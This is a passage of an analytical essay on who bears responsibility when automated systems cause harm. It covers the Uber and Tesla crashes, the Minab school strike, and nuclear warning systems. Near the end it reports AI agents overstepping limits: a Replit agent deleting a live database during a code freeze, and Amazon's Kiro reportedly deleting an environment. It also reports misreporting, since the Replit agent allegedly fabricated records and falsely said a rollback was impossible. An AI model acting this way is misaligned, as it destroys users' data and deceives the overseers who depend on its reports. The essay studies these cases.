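Uber had a reason for each of its choices, but they all relied on the driver, who was supposed to brake during the pause and notice whatever the Volvo system would have detected. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet made note-taking simpler, the company had also removed the second employee from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's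 before the crash.

This was arguably joint harm, because Uber's testing rules required a driver, and Vasquez's presence was the company's main reason for thinking it could do without the other safeguards. The same software would have hit Herzberg with nobody in the driver's seat, which makes the crash look like an ordinary malfunction. But the fairer comparison is with Vasquez in a standard Volvo, which would probably have braked on its own even if she had been watching her show.

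### Key Largo, Florida, 2019

The second crash involved a car on general sale. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class it as "Level 2", which means the driver must watch the road all the time. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had got out of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe to look at the sky, according to Fortune (2025). McGee's car hit the Tahoe, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

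The most detailed public account is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided what could go to a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Autopilot kept to 45 mph on the type of road where the driver, McGee, was using it. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake, but Autosteer kept steering. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and crashed about 66 seconds after the warning appeared. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed.

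The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision and gave only a visual alert, which was of little use because the driver was reaching for the floor. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Tesla argued that the braking system was built to react to a vehicle ahead in the same lane and could not have stopped the car for the side of a parked vehicle. In a statement reported in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), the company added that no technology in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

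Autopilot's design also let McGee misuse it. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane county road. If a driver kept ignoring warnings to pay attention, Autosteer switched off for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 of these "strikeouts" in three months. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

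McGee knew the rules and still relied on the car. He testified that he understood Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job, but he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. A clearer name or manual might correct that belief, but it would do less to help a driver who knows the rules and still expects the car to make up for his lapses.

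It is less clear what McGee would have done without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and other drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot. However, Autosteer made it easier to look away for longer, because a car without it soon drifts when its driver stops paying attention, and the drift usually makes the driver look up. If McGee had kept his foot off the accelerator, Autopilot would have stayed at 45 mph, and the car would have had about half the kinetic energy it had at 62 mph (45² / 62² = 0.53), though it might still have run the stop sign.

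### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Decades before Vasquez and McGee did their job, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining work is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

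People are poor at staying alert for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report its rare double steps. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. Bainbridge drew on such studies of vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

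Taking over is also difficult. Manual skills fade without practice, and the driver will probably have to take over in an unusual situation that requires more skill than normal. A driver who has just looked up must first find out where the other cars are, which someone who had been steering for ten minutes would already know. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

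People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, according to research cited by NTSB investigators. The investigators use the term automation complacency for failing to monitor a system closely enough, usually because it seldom goes wrong. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times. On a route like that, a driver can almost always glance away without consequence.

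Vasquez's show was already streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not fade after half an hour of honest effort, and vigilance research explains less about her case than it seems to. But Uber had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule in under a year, although it seldom checked. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. An employer that finds so many trained people breaking the same rule in a dull job should expect more of them to do it.

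The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), similarly found that Autopilot took over much of the driving from Tesla's customers but did too little to make sure they paid attention. Tesla then recalled the cars to change the software. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the new version would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash, but she conceded that he might have been distracted even when driving without it.

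### Who paid

Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible for the Tempe crash. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

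The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of the drugs in her blood.

McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the Key Largo case came to trial, but Tesla fought it. Until then, Tesla had not faced a significant finding of liability over Autopilot in a litigated case, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let the jury consider whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, and whether Tesla should pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are added to any compensation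 for the victims.

Under Florida law, a defect must be a substantial factor in an injury for the manufacturer to be liable, but it need not be the only cause. A design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. Tesla argued that the law does not require anyone to make a foolproof product and that McGee alone caused the crash. The plaintiffs replied that his carelessness was foreseeable because Autopilot encouraged it. They also pointed out that General Motors already prevented drivers from using its comparable system, Super Cruise, on roads it was not meant for.

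In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. Law360's running record of the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, lists a verdict of $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed all of the punitive damages plus 33% of the remaining $129 million, or about $43 million, for a total of $243 million. Because of the punitive award, Tesla owes about three quarters of the verdict even though it had a third of the fault.

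Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she refused in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that their fallback request is to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the company would owe about $170 million.

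In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot had defects and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeals court could still change both the amount awarded and the finding of fault.

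The contrast between the two cases partly reflects the kind of court involved. A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, but a criminal court has to decide whether prosecutors have proved a particular defendant guilty and cannot assign a percentage of guilt. If Herzberg's family had taken Uber to trial, a jury might have split the fault in that case too.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known case that such gaps exist. His argument can be put in five steps:

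1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator meets this condition.
3. Some machines learn while they are in use, so they come to follow rules that no programmer wrote.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then fully predict or control what such a machine does.
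5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes, although people may still want to hold someone responsible.

The argument is roughly valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp dispute the first in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that designers, manufacturers and regulators can be indirectly to blame for harm they did not foresee in detail, if they allowed an unacceptable level of risk. Similarly, a dog's owner can be to blame for a bite without having predicted which child the dog would bite. If nobody fell short of any reasonable standard, the harm is blameless, like a death from lightning, and no culprit is missing.

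Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on what people agree about responsibility while they are developing a technology, and that they can therefore assign duties in advance.

The Tempe crash supports the critics. Uber's engineers could have predicted that the software would sometimes reclassify an object, even if nobody could have predicted that it would label Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. They had also chosen to erase an object's history whenever the software reclassified it. The problems were fixable. By the end of the year, Uber had changed the software to keep the history and allow for people crossing mid-block, and had made Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system. In a simulation of the crash, a version of Uber's software from September 2018 started braking more than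 four seconds before the original moment of impact.

There was more uncertainty about the machine in the Key Largo crash. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself, because the systems depended on one another in ways that outsiders could not see. The case against Tesla did not depend on settling this question, though Matthias might take the uncertainty as support for his fourth premise. There was other evidence of what people knew and could have changed before the crash. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better, and Tesla had not responded. (Tesla says that NHTSA rejected the advice.) The company also had the record of McGee's strikeouts.

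The critics' reply is weaker where the standard is unclear. Suppose Uber had kept both employees in the car and all its braking systems on, and the car had still killed someone. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the death blameless if the risk had been acceptable, but somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. In 2018 Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside. If nobody defines a duty before someone dies, a jury has little basis for deciding whether anyone breached it.

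### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people assign blame too readily and to the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies the idea to people who are blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the later discussion focused on their mistakes.

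Vasquez fits the description only in part. She could have put the phone away, and an attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But she had no control over the suppressed braking, the late alarm or the empty seat beside her, and no one at Uber was convicted for those. McGee fits it less well, because he chose the speed and repeatedly got around the lockouts. But if Tesla persuades the appeals court that he was the sole cause, he will bear all the legal fault, and Tesla will pay no damages for a design that allowed 23 strikeouts.

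Elish's idea can also excuse too much. Drivers who ignore the road are not innocent just because a company made it easy to do so. It helps to ask whether a careful person in that seat could have prevented the harm, and how many people would stay careful there for months. In both crashes a careful driver could have prevented the harm, so the driver deserves some blame. But probably not many people would stay careful for that long, and whoever designed the job is responsible for that.

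Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate runs several problems together. They distinguish four gaps, which a court can close only in part:

| Gap | What is missing | How it bears on the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame or punish | Vasquez's conviction and the Florida verdict both found someone, though neither settled every failure |
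| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain what they and the system did | Vasquez could not have explained why the car failed to brake |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | Arizona had no process for approving Uber's tests |
| Active responsibility | People with the knowledge, means and motivation to prevent harm | Uber had no dedicated safety manager; Tesla logged McGee's misuse but let it continue |

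The last gap mattered most in both crashes because closing it could have saved lives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Vasquez and McGee nominally had that role, but each car gave its driver too little information, in time, to perform it without constantly watching the road.

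AI agents, which use tools to carry out sequences of actions, fit Matthias's premises better than either car did. Uber's engineers wrote the rule that erased an object's history, and a colleague could have read it and objected, but nobody writes down in advance each step an agent will take. The critics can still reply that whoever deploys an agent chooses which files, accounts and money it can reach. But when one agent does many different jobs, it is harder to say which failures that person should have foreseen than it was with Uber's car, which was driving an 11-mile loop. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block.

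## The missile strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. US forces were using AI that day to help select and rank their targets. The people who approved the US strike on the city worked in a long chain of analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders, and they had days to correct a machine, while Vasquez and McGee each had a few seconds.

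Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff at the school started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many children were still waiting for their parents when the first missile struck the school. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian casualties, collected testimony that it hit at about 11:16 and that a second followed less than a minute later.

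The death tolls differ. A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council relied on Iranian officials for its figures, while Airwars matched names across dozens of sources.

| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | Most of them children |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child |
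| UN mission, September | More than 150 | Around 120 schoolchildren |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | All identified by name; 123 were children aged 13 or under |

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in the summer that he didn't think the missiles were American, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised to release the Pentagon's inquiry at the right time. But the evidence against the United States is strong. Reuters reported that an initial internal inquiry found US forces were probably responsible, and the UN mission found reasonable grounds for the same conclusion. In a separate record, Airwars (2026) notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), did not mention Minab when he denied that American munitions had hit 38 other schools and medical sites.

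The causes are harder to establish. Satellite images show the site's history, and officials have spoken publicly about using AI in the campaign, but most of the other evidence comes from anonymous officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026, after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials.

### A school in a database of military sites

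The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that commercial images from 2017 and 2018 showed separate entrances, brightly painted structures and a football field. The school had a website and was active on social media.

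US databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes there in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Accounts differ on how much the analyst had understood. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but the Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions only changes to the site. If the right people had read it, a note identifying a school should have been enough to remove the building from any target list, while a note about new walls would only have given them a reason to look again.

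The main target database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors described long-standing problems in 2020. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times after the conversion without correcting its entry.

The New York Times reported that the targeting staff used images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, because an image from early 2019 should have included the walls and the football field. "Seven years" may be a loose estimate, or the walls and field may have been visible and reviewers mistook the site for a base because they expected one.

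### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that a commander can now use the system to choose a target, find the unit best placed to attack it and select a weapon, all on one screen. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the system replaced eight or nine separate ones.

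In late 2024 Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, became part of Maven. Reports of its work in Iran conflict:

- The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
- Military Times says that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.
- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a narrower job, scanning and summarising documents.
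- A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively but that it did not draw up target lists.

The last source had an interest in distancing Claude from the strike on the school. But the accounts may overlap more than they seem to, because a model that summarises a thousand files and puts them in order has helped to make a target list, even if every site on it came from an existing database.

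No public evidence shows that either program proposed the school. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed site like the Minab base would probably have come from a list that CENTCOM had built up over decades. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects has little bearing on this case, because the building's coordinates were already on file and the mistake was in how it was classified. Pentagon data from 2024 put that accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts.

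### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. Target reviews took place before the attack but were also rushed. According to The New Indian Express, officials told Bloomberg that diplomacy had collapsed shortly before the operation and that staff had to assess and approve over 1,000 potential targets within days.

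The number of targets matters even if reviewers work as carefully as ever. Suppose that one database entry in 200 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, and that reviewers catch 80% of these. One approved target in 1,000 is then a mistake. A campaign against 100 targets would probably avoid such mistakes altogether, while one against 13,000 would make about 13. If haste lowers the share that reviewers catch to 60%, the number of mistakes doubles. (These rates are invented, since nobody has published the real ones.)

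The demand for so many strikes came from people. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials blamed the shortage of time on the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault. Maven helped make that order feasible. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success.

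The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who worked to protect civilians. CENTCOM's team for this work went from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon also shrank its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered it to set up in 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped updates to the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The lists were already out of date when he worked there, so keeping the staff would not have guaranteed that the school was listed.

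People made the final decision. The target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders, any of whom could have objected. US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has said publicly whether staff vetted this target.

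### The corrections that never arrived

In Leveson's terms, the strike passed through several control loops, and someone in each could have stopped it. The table is based on officials' accounts of the unpublished inquiry.

| Who | What they controlled | What they believed | What did not reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database staff | The site's classification | It was an IRGC facility | The analyst's note from 2019 |
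| Civilian-protection staff | The lists of protected sites | The lists were out of date | The people and time to update them |
| Planners | Which sites joined the opening attack | The site was military, and some expected Maven to catch outdated records | A warning that the record was old |
| Reviewers and lawyers | Whether a target stayed on the list | The site was military | Evidence from outside the database, such as a recent image |
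| Commanders | The order to fire | A military target had passed its reviews | An objection from anyone below them |

Most of these people depended on the same record. If five reviewers each missed one error in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one error in 100,000 would get past them all. But when all five check a target against the same outdated entry, the fifth review adds almost nothing to the first. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the site's classification stayed high throughout. Each approval may have made the next reviewer more confident, although it contained no new information about the building.

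According to the officials, some CENTCOM staff also expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was responsible for data quality, but said users can come to expect more of a system than its contract requires. If this is right, planners took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, though nobody had assigned Maven to check it. This is an error of omission like that of the mammogram readers who looked less carefully where the AI had marked nothing.

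The UN mission gives a different account of what commanders believed. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but did not adequately verify it. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a commander might have raised the priority of a site already on the list. But the failures they describe need different fixes. Connecting the databases would have exposed the old classification, but it would not have tested a new report of the commander's whereabouts.

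### People, data, software or process

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI, but officials soon pointed to human error. In March they told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and former military officials told Albergotti that analysts had failed to notice or record the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or a simple web search would have found the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it doesn't show that AI played no part in the strike, since Maven was in use and no warning reached the people who needed it.

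Investigators reportedly take a less favourable view of the software, or at least of how CENTCOM used it. Bloomberg's sources, officials familiar with the inquiry, listed heavy reliance on Maven alongside the old data, the rushed timetable and the staff cuts. Their account came six months after the early denials, but it is second-hand and refers to "some" staff without establishing whether those people handled the Minab target.

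Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If Maven displayed the record it received, the company is right in a narrow sense. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule a target out. This shows that Maven could be made to check intelligence, though it does not prove that Palantir had a duty to add such checks before the strike. The Pentagon, which bought the system, could also have asked for them.

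Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks all of this pays too much attention to the technology. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon's way of choosing targets was at fault, whether or not it used AI. Before Hegseth's cuts, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. Research on more than 2,000 incidents had also found that misidentification caused half of the incidents in Afghanistan. She doubts that putting a person in the loop is enough, because people defer to machines and confusing displays mislead them.

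Her explanation fits the known facts best, partly because it includes the others. A process includes its databases, its software and the time allowed for review, so her explanation can't show how much the AI contributed. It is still useful because it identifies who could have changed the process. The Pentagon set the timetable, cut the staff and left the databases unconnected. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, reached a similar conclusion. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

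When responsibility is spread over so many people, none of them may be held accountable. The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), written before the war, proposes holding people accountable at each point where they shape or use a system, rather than looking for one person to blame for everything. This would help prevent the problem only if someone published who had done what. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike. After a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

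The legal judgment depends on how much the attackers knew. Amnesty International argues that relying on outdated intelligence would seriously breach the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The UN mission went further and called the strike a war crime, because in its view US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and recklessly went ahead. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. If everyone in the chain was sincerely confident in the classification, it is hard to call them reckless unless they knew how unreliable their records were. Bryant's remark about the no-strike lists suggests that some people at the Pentagon did know.

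### Would the strike have happened without AI?

On its own, Maven would have harmed nobody, because it could not order a launch. An automatic version that fired at every site in the database would presumably have hit the school too, since nothing reported about Maven suggests that it would have rejected the school's entry.

The human baseline is much less certain. Armed forces bombed the wrong places long before they had Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not have the embassy's current location, and that an intelligence officer's doubts had failed to stop the strike. The Minab strike closely resembles this one, since both involved an outdated record and a warning that didn't reach the people who needed it. Crootof also cites the Kabul strike and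 a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

People working without AI could therefore have made this mistake. Whether they would have made it on 28 February depends on two facts that nobody has published. The first is the site's rank on the target list. If planners without Maven could have prepared only 300 strikes for the first day, a base near the Strait of Hormuz might still have been among them, or it might have been left until somebody had time to look at a new image. The second is whether the people who handled this target skipped a check because they trusted Maven. If so, the harm was probably joint. If they would have approved the same file on paper in the same few days, AI did not contribute to this strike, though it may still have increased the number of mistakes across the campaign.

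Older military technology raises the same difficulty. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Crootof blames automation bias, because the crew believed the ship's Aegis combat system when it marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet. The Lieber Institute article says that the technology correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, and that crew members under stress reported the opposite. It also criticizes the display, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing. Sailors had to work that out in their heads during a firefight, although an engineer had suggested displaying it. Nearly four decades later, despite an official investigation, there is still no agreement on how much of the error was the crew's and how much was the machine's.

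### The same chain with nuclear weapons

After Minab, the military could still correct its database before the next day's strikes. Leaders who launch nuclear missiles because of a false warning cannot recall them, and the other side may fire back before anyone discovers the mistake. A false warning could have led to such a launch on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up a chain that ended with the Soviet leadership. He instead reported a malfunction, which turned out to be correct, because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had misled the satellites' sensors.

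Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and that he did not fully trust a system the Soviet Union had rushed into service. Ground radar also failed to confirm the launches. He therefore had independent reasons to doubt the system's warning, which the reviewers at Minab seem to have lacked. But Petrov said he had been far from certain, and his superiors might have rejected the warning too.

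A better warning system could make an officer in Petrov's position less sceptical of its alarms. Suppose a system detects every real attack, a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and a false alarm comes on one day in 1,000. Only about 1% of alarms are then real. If AI reduces false alarms to one day in 10,000, about 9% are real, so the officer should still expect any given alarm to be false. But the officer will now see a false alarm about once in 27 years, instead of about once in three. Most officers would finish their careers without learning from experience that the system can be wrong.

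Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how such trust varies with what people know about AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make military officers too trusting. The experiment can't confirm this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew and didn't teach any of them about AI.

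The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions. The West Point cadets described earlier were closer to the people who would do such work, and they rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. In a warning centre, rejecting good advice would mean dismissing a real attack. Neither experiment tested several layers of approval, where each person sees that colleagues have already agreed.

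An AI could also advise on how to respond to a warning. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five LLMs run fictional countries in a turn-based wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In about 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give way.

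Such results depend on the wargame. A model that plays a leader in an invented crisis may be imitating fiction and strategy books, and it faces no real consequences. People also behave oddly in wargames, so models need to be compared with human players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly in particular actions.

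These wargames tested AI alone, or AI and people separately. None tested a president or general who receives a model's advice and then decides, which is the arrangement governments are most likely to adopt. A cautious leader might ignore an aggressive recommendation, but a leader with ten minutes to decide might consider only the options the model listed. If the list left out waiting for more evidence, it could do harm even if the model made no recommendation.

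In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia was not a party to either statement. These promises usefully rule out a machine that launches by itself. But the strike on Minab would have satisfied the version that Biden and Xi agreed, because people decided to fire. The 2022 wording also covers the information leaders use to decide, but a person can be involved in producing that information and still pass on an error.

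Nuclear forces can check a computer's warning against independent sources, a protection that was apparently missing at Minab. In November 1979 computers at the North American air defence command displayed a huge Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. The computers were processing the wrong information correctly, much as Maven may have done. Officers contacted the stations that ran the warning satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and the alarm ended within minutes. The check worked because the stations did not get their information from those computers. Software that merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment would save time in a crisis, but officers would still need access to the separate readings and enough time to ask for them.

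## People supervising AI agents at work

AI agents act on their own, as Uber's car did, but many also ask for permission first, which should let a person stop a mistake before it does damage. In three incidents between July 2025 and February 2026, agents with access to live systems reportedly deleted things their users wanted to keep. Nobody was hurt, and the people in charge were professionals who knew such software makes mistakes.

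### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code at a user's request. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program, and had written some of his rules in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also been instructed to show all proposed changes before making them.

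The agent deleted the live database on the ninth day. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that 1,206 records of executives were lost and that the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage, though a motive is hard to establish.

When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. The rollback did work, Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The wrong answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin was relying on the agent that made the error to report on its own work.

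According to Tom's Hardware, the agent's explanation was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is poor evidence of the cause, because an LLM asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He also announced automatic separation of live and development databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the code (Fortune, 2025).

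The loss depended on both Lemkin and the agent, since he had no reason to wipe his own database and the agent would have had none to wipe without him. The case is still close to an ordinary malfunction, because Lemkin had forbidden what the agent did. It counts as joint harm mainly because of how the work was arranged. Lemkin treated a written instruction as if it would block the agent, and Replit had built a service in which the agent could change live data despite the instruction.

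### An outage and an inbox

The facts of the Amazon case are disputed. Four people told the Financial Times that in December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a system. According to their account, as reported by The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and customers lost the service for 13 hours.

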